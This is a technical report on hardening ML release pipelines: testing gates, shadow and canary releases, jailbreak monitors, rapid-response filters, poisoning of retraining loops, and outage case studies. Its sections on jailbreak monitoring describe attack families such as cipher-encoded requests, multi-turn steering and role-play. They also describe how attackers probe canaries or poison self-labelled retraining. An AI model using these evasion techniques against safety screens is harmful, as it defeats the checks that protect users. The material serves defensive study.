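A model that resists every attack passes after 332 attempts, slightly more than the 299 that a fixed test needs. Each successful attack adds about 255 attempts instead of ending the test. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.1% needs about 445 attempts on average and will eventually pass, while the fixed test would block it a quarter of the time. The gate still needs a maximum number of attempts, and a model that reaches it without passing should fail.

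*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses similar bets to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or made no important difference. A language model grades each answer by estimating how likely it is to be right, and people label a selection. On four updates of open models, labelling mainly the cases where the grader was unsure needed 9.5 times as many labels as the paper's method. A single confident mistake by the grader could change the result, so unless people check confident verdicts often enough, the test has to bet cautiously and needs more labels. A team that has people review an automated grader's verdicts on attacks should therefore include some that the grader was sure about.

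A sequential test covers one release, so a team that releases every week also has to divide its accepted chance of error among its releases. Balachandran gives release number k a share proportional to 1/k², which allows an unlimited number of releases. If the total is 5%, the first release gets about 3% and the 52nd about 0.001%. The 52nd needs only about three times as many labels as the first, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the release's share. This assumes fresh data for every release.

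Adding newly discovered attacks during a test changes what the test measures. The method in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) restarts the test whenever the set of cases grows and gives each version a share of the accepted error.

### Attacks outside the sample

These bounds apply to attacks like those in the test, but a real attacker looks for one that the test missed. Suppose none of 10,000 independent attacks works on a chatbot, which puts the success rate for attacks of that kind below 0.03%. If someone then finds a new phrasing that works every time, the bound is still correct, but it doesn't cover that phrasing.

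More images cannot make up for a weak attack. Testing Melis and colleagues' gradient-hiding ResNet-18 on 156,955 images would cut the random error to 1 point, but the test would still overstate the model's robustness by about 11 points if it left out Square Attack. Once random error is down to a few points, extra computing time is usually better used on a stronger or different attack than on more test cases.

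## Gradual release, rollback and updates to the defences

A gate cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so some weaknesses will show up only in live traffic. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes how Google's reliability engineers came to assume that every new release may contain a bug. A gradual release limits how many users such a fault reaches, and a rollback shortens the time they are exposed to it.

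### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate processes real requests but has no effect on users:

1. The server sends each request to the current model and a copy to the candidate.
2. The user gets the current model's answer.
3. The system logs both answers.
4. The team examines the requests on which the two models disagree.

This is a good way to measure false alarms, and Anthropic used it for a month to find the refusal rate of its jailbreak classifiers. For attacks, the most useful cases are inputs that the current model flags and the candidate lets through. Suppose the malware detector handles a million files a day and the two versions disagree on 0.5% of them, or 5,000 files, which is far too many to review. If only the current model flags 150 of these, people can check them the same day. Each malicious one is an attack that the release would have missed.

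Attackers see only the current model's outputs during a shadow run, so they cannot adapt to the candidate. Shadow runs also suit agents poorly. The shadow copy must not send emails or make purchases, so the team cannot see what would have happened after its first action. Copying every request doubles the model's computation, but a sample is often enough.

### Canary release

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary release as, in effect, an experiment that compares two versions. A typical one goes like this:

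1. Send 5% of traffic to the candidate and leave the rest on the current model.
2. Compare the two versions over the same period.
3. If the candidate does much worse, return its traffic to the current model.
4. Otherwise, raise the candidate's share in steps and repeat the comparison at each one.

The team needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The fault is obvious when each version has its own graph but hard to see when all traffic is combined. Comparing the service before and after a release is riskier than comparing versions side by side, because something else may have changed in the meantime. Google also recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics. It recommends running one canary at a time, so a team that releases daily cannot let each canary run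 for a week.

Canary releases seem to work well for ordinary faults. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

### Signals that show an attack

Average metrics rarely reveal a targeted attack. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 100 attacks. A 5% canary gets 50,000 requests and about five attacks. If the current model misses 40% of attacks and the candidate misses 60%, the canary makes one extra mistake a day in 50,000 requests. Even if the team knew the outcome of every attack, it would need about 50 attacks on the canary, or ten days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team usually doesn't know the outcomes, because a successful attack looks like any other accepted request.

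A canary can help an attacker. If the server picks a version at random for each request, someone who sends the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of reaching a 5% canary at least once. Assigning versions by account keeps each account on one version, but an attacker with many accounts can still look for the weaker version.

The following signals are more useful than the average error rate:

| Signal | How to collect it | What it may reveal |
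|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks | Send known attacks to the live service from test accounts | A defence that the deployment has switched off |
| Refusals followed by success | Find accounts that get a near-identical request through after several refusals | Someone searching for a way past the defence |
| One-sided disagreement | Run the old model on a sample of canary traffic and count what it alone flags | A weakness introduced by this release |
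| Unfamiliar clusters | Group inputs that differ from the training data | A new attack, or a harmless change in use |
| Harmful outcomes | Collect fraud reports, complaints and harmful answers | Attacks that passed every check |

Planted attacks give the quickest result, since the team already knows the right answer. The team should exclude them from the training data.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor looks for unfamiliar clusters in the traffic behind its prompt screen. The system converts each conversation into an embedding and computes a novelty score:

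s(x) = average of (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))) over the 10 nearest training examples x′

Here φ(x) is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. It then groups them and alerts people only when a group has at least 30 conversations. This finds new topics that look like ordinary text, but an attacker who needs only a few attempts stays below the threshold.

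*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that looks for reusable jailbreaks. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a reusable jailbreak. In the paper's tests, the monitor found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and falsely flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

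The monitor did worse on two automated attacks that were not in the data, catching 79% and 51% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A classifier trained on earlier jailbreaks caught 14% and 10%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking requests.

### Rolling back

A rollback is fastest when the previous version is still loaded on the servers. The team then does the following:

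1. Stop the rollout and send all traffic to the last good version.
2. Restore the input contract and thresholds that belong to that version.
3. Keep any attack filters added since then.
4. Replay recent attacks against the restored system.
5. Mark the withdrawn version in the registry so that the pipeline cannot release it again.

The third step matters because the older model may be vulnerable to an attack that the newer one had learned to resist. If the filters are part of the model's release package, rolling back the model removes them too.

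Replaying the attack also helps identify which release introduced the weakness. If the attack fails against the restored model, the withdrawn release probably introduced it. If the attack works on both versions, the weakness is older and the rollback has not fixed it. Watching live traffic is a poorer test because the attacker may have stopped.

### Releasing filters separately

A team can version blocking rules and small classifiers separately from the main model and release them without changing it. A filter can be ready within hours, but retraining a frontier language model takes so much time and money that, according to Piet and colleagues, its training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months. Even OpenAI's loop for hardening its models seems to take five to six weeks per cycle.

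Suppose an analyst confirms at 9:00 that attackers are evading the malware detector by adding a particular block of unused bytes. By 10:00 the team has written a rule that recognises the block, and runs it for an hour without blocking anything. At a million files a day, the rule checks about 41,700 files in that hour. If it flags no harmless ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.007% on its false-alarm rate, or 72 files a day. The team can start blocking with the rule on a small share of traffic at 11:00 and on all of it by the afternoon.

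The next weekly retraining includes examples of the attack and may train the detector to catch variants the rule misses. Once the new model resists the attack by itself, the team can remove the rule. An expiry date on each rule helps, because old rules keep causing false alarms after people have forgotten why they exist.

Separate releases create more combinations for the gate to test, and the service should log both version numbers with every request.

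### Responding to a few observed attacks

A filter that recognises only the exact attack observed is easy to avoid. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a defence could learn a whole family of jailbreaks from one example. They used six attack strategies, such as putting requests in cipher or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several messages. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks on other harmful requests. The team then used these attacks to update the defence in five ways:

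- write text patterns that match the attacks
- fine-tune the classifier that screens prompts
- train a simple classifier on embeddings
- show the screening model the most similar known attacks
- add a protective instruction to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the screen worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and of altered versions more than 15-fold. Text patterns also did well on the original strategies but much worse on altered ones. With fine-tuning, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded without the generated attacks, compared with about 1.3% when they were included.

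Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the team trained and tested the screen on harmless conversations from the same collection. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker tried to beat the updated screen. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage. Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the first attack.

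*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is designed to detect attacks automatically. It flags prompts that differ from its training data and is then updated on them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for Meta's Llama Guard.

Sangfor's system, which Ming and colleagues describe, has updated a commercial product since April 2026. People confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then spend five hours writing about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system takes three hours to check and select them. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter screening model takes another six hours on eight H100s. The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if it needs an extra stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. These totals seem to leave out release review.

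The table shows F1 scores on six new threats, tested mainly with real traffic.

| New threat | Before the updates | After six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73% | 96% | 94% |
| False claims about territory | 22% | 99% | 19% |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61% | 99% | 70% |
| Help with gambling | 52% | 98% | 86% |
| Role-play | 84% | 98% | 94% |
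| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58% | 97% | 93% |

AdaptiveGuard never triggered an update for the second and third threats, because the text looked ordinary. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the comparison used the company's own traffic. Sangfor's screen scored between 92% and 97% on three test sets built from other researchers' attacks.

Updates had to correct false alarms as well as missed attacks. The original screen caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 67% of harmless role-play. After the relevant updates, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and blocked under 2% of the role-play.

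A new version goes into production if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Losses within this limit could add up to 25 points over five updates, but the measured loss on the first threat was 0.4 points. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and people took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

### CrowdStrike's content update

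Defence updates can cause serious failures. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the computer. The company sends new detection rules to sensors in small "channel files", without changing the program. These rules are separate from the sensor's machine-learning models.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The first rules accepted any value in the 21st field, as did the test cases, so the mismatch had no effect. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a field that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

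The tool that checked new rules also expected 21 fields, so it approved the update. The sensor had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had not staged the release, so the faulty file reached more than a small group of machines. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS machines do not use that file and kept working. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

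CrowdStrike added the missing check to the sensor on 25 July, and on 27 July began checking the number of fields whenever it builds the program. It now tests every new rule and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each release. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

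On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused the query that builds its bot-detection feature file to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features but now exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare had no effective check on the file before distributing it, and the software crashed instead of continuing with the last good version, so websites returned errors. Customers on an older version of the software got a bot score of zero for every request, so those who blocked bots would also have blocked many real visitors.

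The failure looked like an attack at first. Only part of the database had received the change, so the network sometimes got good files and sometimes bad ones, and kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence. Engineers stopped the automatic updates at 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the outage began, and had a good file in place worldwide by 14:30. All systems were working normally at 17:06.

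Cloudflare planned to check its own generated files as strictly as files from users, add more ways to switch off a feature across the network, and review how each part of the software handles errors.

Simple checks might have contained either failure with little delay. Counting features takes a fraction of a second, and trying each new file on 1% of machines for five minutes would have delayed Cloudflare's updates by only that long. Each file would need its own trial, since a bad file could follow a good one. A filter release should also include a test in the software that will load the file, and that software should keep using the last good version if loading fails.

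### Retraining automatically on observed attacks

A pipeline can also retrain on the attacks it observes. Retraining requires labels, but an attack that succeeded probably has the wrong label. Piet and colleagues studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, using the previous week's version to label the new prompts. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, as many as a detector retrained with human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

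The method depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of it and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate, about the same as with no retraining. The detector also did worse when it was retrained only on the prompts it had classified with the least confidence. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and it simulated most of the attack traffic from votes on a jailbreak website.

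An attacker who knows that a detector is retrained on its own labels can exploit them. The toy malware detector gave the altered file that fooled it a 45% probability of being malicious, so if it labelled its own data, it would record the file as harmless. If the attacker submits thousands of similar files, the next version may give them a much lower probability. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who watch how a regularly updated model changes and adjust their poisoned data in response. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that people could gradually shift a language model's behaviour through user feedback, without breaking into any system.

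A pipeline can confuse an attack with ordinary drift. For example, a sudden rise in similar emails could be a spam campaign or a popular new service sending receipts. The pipeline will learn to block the receipts if it treats them as attacks, or to accept the spam if it treats it as a change in normal email. The statistics may look the same in both cases. At Sangfor, people decide whether each unfamiliar cluster is a threat, a harmless change or noise.

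Removing human confirmation makes updates faster but easier to manipulate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its knowledge of jailbreaks weekly or monthly from public datasets and research papers, without human intervention, so someone could try to influence it by publishing misleading data. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly because it makes their system harder to poison.

Three safeguards reduce the risk:

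- **Quarantine:** new examples wait for a week or two before training. Fraud reports and later malware verdicts can then correct their labels. A limit on the number of examples from each account makes flooding harder. A filter can block the known attack in the meantime.
- **Human review:** people check each new cluster, a sample of the rest, and some labels that the detector was sure about.
- **A fixed reference set:** people label a set of attacks and harmless inputs that the pipeline never uses for training. Every retrained model must still do well on it.

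*Online AutoML* (2026) cites a survey that found that systems learning from live data are especially vulnerable to poisoning because they have no offline validation checkpoints. A reference set provides such a checkpoint. It should include the altered malware file with its correct label, so that a detector that has learned to accept the file fails the test. But an attacker may plant a weakness that no example in the set triggers, so the team should add newly confirmed attacks. These should go in a separate, dated part, with the original examples left unchanged, so that scores remain comparable.

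If poisoned data gets through, the team needs a way to remove its effects. Sangfor trains each new version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept, so it can discard a bad update completely. A team that fine-tunes each version from the previous one would have to restore a version from before the poisoning and repeat every later update without the bad data.

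## Two published pipelines and what they measured

Most measurements of these defences come from experiments on one part of a pipeline, but two studies from 2026 combine several parts. The first hardens a pedestrian detector before release, and the second retrains a digit classifier automatically when its accuracy falls.

### A pedestrian detector with four defences

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build security into every stage of an MLOps pipeline, with eight job roles, threat modelling and written policies. The study appeared in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, according to Carleton University's *New Publication* (2026). The test case is a model that finds pedestrians in street photographs, as a self-driving car must. The data set, CityPersons, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images.

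The detector draws a box around each pedestrian and gives it a confidence score. A lower confidence threshold finds more pedestrians but also produces more false boxes. Researchers therefore average the share of pedestrians missed, on a logarithmic scale, over nine thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false box per image. The result is called the log-average miss rate. The figures below are for the "Reasonable" setting, which counts only pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

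Zhang and colleagues combined four defences:

- **CutMix** pastes patches of one training image into another, along with their labels, to dilute poisoned examples.
- **Early stopping** ends training when the validation result has not improved for 15 epochs.
- **PGD training** uses a budget of ε = 0.02.
- **Distillation** passes on what one model has learned to another.

They used three attacks separately, in pairs and all together. The poisoning attack moved the centre of each pedestrian label to something else, such as a tree, with a probability of 10%. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the model's decision would change and moves the image just past that point.

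| Attack | Miss rate, no defence | Miss rate, four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

Per 1,000 pedestrians, the defended detector misses about 15 more than the undefended one when nobody is attacking, and about 207 fewer under FGSM.

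The loss of 1.5 points without an attack is small, but so are the differences between competing detectors. *VLPD* (2023), which introduced this detector, reported a miss rate of 9.41%, compared with 11.0% for the older design it improved on. The defences therefore reduced accuracy by about as much as the newer design had improved it.

Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each condition and no spread across repeated runs. Some of the variation looks random. In the setting for small pedestrians, the undefended detector missed 42.8% under FGSM but only 38.9% when the attacker had also poisoned its training data, although a second attack would not normally help the detector. The benefit under FGSM is far too large to be random, but the 1.5-point loss might be random.

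The study also leaves open whether the attacks used the defended model's own gradients. If the team computed the gradients on the undefended model, the right-hand column shows resistance only to transferred attacks, which are usually weaker.

### Which defence did the work

Zhang and colleagues compared the full combination with CutMix alone, distillation alone, and PGD training with early stopping. When the attacker poisoned 15% of the data, the full combination missed about 22% of pedestrians, PGD training with early stopping 30%, CutMix 35% and distillation 40%. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, the full combination missed less than 25% and PGD training with early stopping about 35%. With all three attacks together at their highest strengths, the full combination missed about 40% and PGD training with early stopping more than 55%.

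The paper also notes that PGD training with early stopping sometimes matched or beat the full combination. No run left out just one of the defences, so a team cannot tell whether it could, for example, drop distillation without losing protection.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software for testing defences together and ran about 700 combinations. They found that a defence's effect on the others depends on the pipeline stage at which a team applies it and on the order of the defences within a stage. They brought only 11 of the 35 published defences they examined into the common pipeline. A team that copies the pedestrian detector's recipe should expect some work to make the parts fit, and should measure the combination on its own model, because results for separate defences do not settle how well they work together.

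### Epochs are not hours

Zhang and colleagues measure how much training each run needed by the number of epochs until the miss rate stopped improving. The last column below gives an estimate of total computation relative to the undefended run, counting K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch for K-step PGD. The study does not give K, so the column shows estimates for K = 1 and K = 10.

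| Training | Epochs | Miss rate | Computation if K = 1 or K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 290 | 11.3% | 1 |
| PGD training, ε = 0.02 | 320 | 16.35% | 2.2 or 12 times |
| PGD training, ε = 0.04 | 450 | 23.65% | 3.1 or 17 times |

Hardening with the smaller budget takes 10% more epochs, but the extra passes in each epoch add far more training time. Even a one-step attack would roughly double the computation. The study gives no training time in hours, so a team cannot use it to judge whether training would fit into a nightly or weekly schedule.

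The miss rates also differ from the main results. The undefended detector misses 11.3% in these runs and 9.9% in the main results. The 11.3% matches the main result for small pedestrians, but if these runs used that setting, the defended detector should miss about 14.0%, not 16.35%. The remaining difference could be because these runs stopped after 10 epochs without improvement instead of 15, and may have left out CutMix and distillation.

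For the same training budget, the loss without an attack is 1.5, 2.7 or 5 points, depending on the figures used. Pairing the 320 epochs with the 1.5-point loss would be misleading.

### Where the 8 milliseconds come from

On an A100 graphics card, the protected system took 47 milliseconds per frame, compared with 39 for the unprotected one. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. One card could process about 21 frames a second with the protection, instead of 25 without it.

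Zhang and colleagues say the delay occurs because input validation adds 5 to 8 milliseconds per frame and adversarially trained models take 15% to 20% longer to answer. The second reason is doubtful, because adversarial training alone does not slow a model's answers. They support it by citing *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which is about making adversarial training faster rather than how fast the trained model answers.

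Together, the two reasons would also add more time than was measured. A 15% to 20% increase would raise 39 milliseconds to between 45 and 47, and validation would raise that to between 50 and 55. Validation at the top of its range is enough to explain the whole measured difference. Other parts of the system could still contribute. For example, a detector that proposes more boxes needs more time to remove duplicates.

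The benefit of the validation is less clear. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues class CutMix and early stopping as input-validation measures, but both act during training and add nothing to the time per frame. They do not describe the live check that takes 5 to 8 milliseconds, or report its detection or false-alarm rate. The miss rates under attack are therefore evidence for the training defences, while most of the response time comes from a check whose benefit has not been measured.

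The paper suggests several ways to reduce the delay. Storing the model's numbers with less precision left an overhead of 8%, or about 3 milliseconds, and kept 94% of the robustness. The paper also proposes checking fewer frames on motorways than in busy streets, but an attacker who knew this would attack on the motorway.

### What "80% of baseline performance" means

The study's written release rule requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under FGSM with ε up to 0.03 and DeepFool with an overshoot up to 0.03 before it goes into production. The rule does not specify how to measure performance, so the table applies two possible measures to the published results. The baseline is each detector's own result without an attack. Subtracting the log-average miss rate from 100% gives only an approximate detection rate.

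| Detector and attack | Share of detection rate kept | Miss rate compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, FGSM | 71% | 3.6 times |
| No defence, DeepFool | 68% | 3.9 times |
| Four defences, FGSM | 96% | 1.3 times |
| Four defences, DeepFool | 92% | 1.6 times |

The defended detector passes easily when judged by detection rate, while the undefended one fails. Both fail when judged by miss rate. The defended detector misses 31% more pedestrians under FGSM and 59% more under DeepFool, and a 20% limit on losses would normally rule out both increases. Miss rate seems the better measure for a car, since each missed pedestrian is a possible accident.

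The detection-rate version is also lenient. It would let the defended detector's miss rate rise from 11.4% to 29.1% under attack. The worse a detector performs without an attack, the higher the miss rate it is allowed under attack. One that normally missed 23.65% of pedestrians could miss 38.9% under attack and pass, although the undefended detector fails with a lower miss rate of 35.6%. A fixed ceiling on the miss rate under attack would prevent this.

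DeepFool's overshoot is a poor way to set the strength of a test. The attack first computes a change r that should be just large enough to alter the model's decision, then applies (1 + ξ)·r, where ξ is the overshoot. An overshoot of 0.03 makes the change 3% larger than r, but r can be any size. A release rule needs a limit on the total change, such as ε in FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit their own results, so the defended detector's pass is not independent evidence for the rule. The rule also omits PGD. Their policies require both a data scientist and a security engineer to approve every model update, which might take longer than any of the automated tests, but the study does not measure approval time.

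### Automatic hardening in Kubeflow

Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, take the opposite approach and harden a model only after an attack has begun. Kubeflow is an open-source platform for training and running models on a cluster of machines. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A user uploads a trusted data set. Kubeflow trains a classifier on it and stores the model with its accuracy on clean data.
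2. The program that serves the model tracks its accuracy on incoming data.
3. If accuracy falls more than 5% below the stored value, the program tells Kubeflow to start PGD training.
4. Kubeflow loads the stored model and trains it for 20 more epochs, with 20 attack steps per batch.

The test used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the table, "transferred" attacks are FGSM examples made for the original model, and "fresh" attacks are FGSM examples made for the hardened one.

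| Attack ε | Training ε | Original model | Hardened, transferred attacks | Hardened, fresh attacks | Hardened, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 64.4% | 91.8% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 64.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 33.4% | 88.2% | 83.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 33.4% | 89.4% | 83.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 33.4% | 89.8% | 82.2% | 98.6% |

Hardening recovers most of the lost accuracy and reduces accuracy on clean digits very little. The relevant figures here are those for fresh attacks, because the assumed attacker is an insider who can read stored models and, having copied the first model, could probably copy its replacement too. Restricting access to the storage would be a simpler defence against that person and would need no retraining.

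Bouras and colleagues recommend a training budget equal to the attack's strength or slightly above it. The pipeline measures only how far accuracy has fallen, not how strong the attack is, so the team would have to guess. At an attack strength of 0.25, a wrong guess made little difference, because accuracy varied by only about a point across the three training budgets. At 0.15, a budget that was too low (0.10) lowered accuracy against fresh attacks by almost 3 points.

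### How strong the tests were

Every attack in the Kubeflow results takes a single step. Older work on the same digits gives an idea of how much a stronger attack would lower the scores. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a network hardened with PGD classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 90.4% when PGD could start from 20 different points. The Kubeflow model scored 83.3%, already well below the older network's result under FGSM, and could lose more or fewer than these 5 points under a stronger attack.

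The training attack may be part of the cause. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, so an attack that starts from the clean image cannot reach a budget of 0.25 or 0.30. The three largest budgets would then produce identical attacks, yet clean accuracy falls steadily from 99.0% to 98.6% as the budget grows. This suggests that the training code used a random start, which Bouras and colleagues do not mention.

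A random start does not make up for too few steps. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, so with a budget of 0.25, a pixel that starts at −0.25 when the harmful direction is positive gets only as far as −0.05. If the gradient keeps its sign, pixels end up on average 0.16 in the harmful direction. The 2017 work trained with 40 steps of 0.01. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tests a digit classifier with 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start at budgets up to 0.30, so its strongest PGD tests have the same shortfall.

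MNIST is also an unusually easy data set to defend. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo almost any change of 0.25. Pixel values in photographs are not split this way. The results show that the automated job works, but they are weak evidence of how much robustness it would recover on street scenes or malware.

### When the trigger fires

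The trigger needs correct labels for incoming data. The experiment used labelled digits, but a live service usually gets labels late or not at all, and Bouras and colleagues do not explain where they would come from.

Even with instant labels, the trigger would miss attacks that affect few inputs. If the model is 99% accurate on clean inputs and 33.4% accurate on attacked ones, overall accuracy falls by 5 points only when about 7.6% of inputs are attacks. With 100 attacks in a million requests, it would fall by less than 0.01 points.

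A large attack could trigger retraining repeatedly. If every input is a fresh attack of strength 0.25, the hardened model's accuracy is 83.3%, still more than 15 points below the stored value. The serving program would then start another round of training, and the design has no rule to end the cycle. A fall in accuracy caused by ordinary drift would also start PGD training, although new data would be the better remedy.

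The study gives no retraining time. Measured by number of passes, retraining for 20 epochs with 20 attack steps per training step takes 42 times as much computation as the original 10 epochs. The real ratio would be somewhat lower, since attack steps take less work than training steps. The extra time hardly matters for a small digit classifier, but if the original training took 4 hours, retraining at a ratio of 42 would take a week. The vulnerable model would stay in service for that week unless the team had a filter or an older robust model to use in the meantime.

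The pipeline also has no robustness gate. Nothing checks the hardened model before it goes into service, so a model from a failed training run would still replace the old one.

### What the two studies establish

| | Zhang and colleagues | Bouras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding pedestrians in street photographs | Recognising handwritten digits |
| When hardening happens | Before release | After accuracy falls |
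| Strongest test | Poisoning, FGSM and DeepFool together | FGSM |
| Training cost | Epochs only | Epochs and attack steps only |
| Response time | 39 ms before, 47 ms after | Not reported |
| Rule for release | 80% of baseline performance | None |
| Effect on lead time | Not reported | Not reported |

The pedestrian study is better evidence that hardening can work on realistic images without ruining ordinary performance. The Kubeflow study is more informative about automation because it uses standard pipeline software to connect monitoring to a training job. Neither study follows a model through a series of releases, so they do not show whether the protection lasts when a team retrains every week, or how often a gate would block a release.

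A search of research papers published since 2025 found no production study that reports delivery measures, such as lead time or change fail rate, before and after a team added defences against adversarial attacks. Companies may have published such figures elsewhere. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), the closest match, compares delivery measures before and after adding AI-made decisions to a release pipeline for ordinary software. It involves no adversarial defences, and its results are partly simulated. Its figures are also inconsistent. Lead time falls from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in the results table but from 5.2 to 3.4 hours in the text.

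## What the defences cost a release, and when they are worth it

Without published lead times, a team has to work out the delay from its own pipeline. The delay depends on how long each defence takes and which steps the release must wait for.

### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and its length is the lead time. A step that runs alongside a longer one adds nothing to lead time, though it still uses computing power.

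The table compares three plans for the same model, using illustrative hours. Ten-step PGD training takes 44 hours because each attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass.

| Step | No defences | Everything blocks | Full suite during canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 h | 44 h (ten-step PGD) | 8 h (one-step attack) |
| Ordinary tests | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Attack tests before the canary | none | 12 h | 0.5 h |
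| Canary release | 24 h | 24 h | 24 h |
| Lead time | 29 h | 81 h | 33.5 h |

The second plan adds 52 hours and the third adds 4.5, although both run the same 12-hour attack suite. Most of the difference comes from training. If the second plan ran the suite during the canary period but kept PGD training, its lead time would still be 69.5 hours. If PGD takes five to six times as long as ordinary training, as the benchmark timings suggest, the second plan would take 57 to 61 hours instead of 81.

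In the third plan, the suite finishes 12 hours before the canary does, so it could take twice as long without delaying the release. A 30-hour suite would add 6 hours. Shortening the canary to 4 hours would save only 12 hours, not 20, because the release would then wait for the suite.

Lead time and release frequency can change separately. Every step in the third plan takes at most 24 hours, so the team can train today's model while yesterday's is in its canary, and release one a day. The second plan also allows daily releases if the team has two sets of training machines and starts them on alternate days, but the newest data in each model will be more than three days old when the release is complete. A team that releases weekly has time for either plan.

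Each time a candidate fails the full suite, the team has to train another, and the release takes 57 hours longer in the second plan and 21.5 hours longer in the third. If one candidate in ten fails, the average lead times rise to about 87 and 36 hours.

### The risk in the faster plan

The third plan exposes users for up to 12 hours to a model that has passed only a half-hour attack test. If the canary gets 5% of a million daily requests, and 100 of that million are attacks, the model would handle 25,000 requests in 12 hours, including two or three attacks. An attacker who notices the weaker version may send many more.

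A rollback cannot undo what the model has already let through, such as a malicious file that somebody has opened. Starting the canary before the suite finishes therefore suits a spam filter better than a pedestrian detector. The team should keep the canary at its smallest share until the suite finishes, and the pipeline should automatically withdraw the candidate if it fails the suite.

Running the candidate in shadow until it passes the suite removes this exposure. Lead time is then 45.5 hours with a full canary, or 33.5 hours with a 12-hour one.

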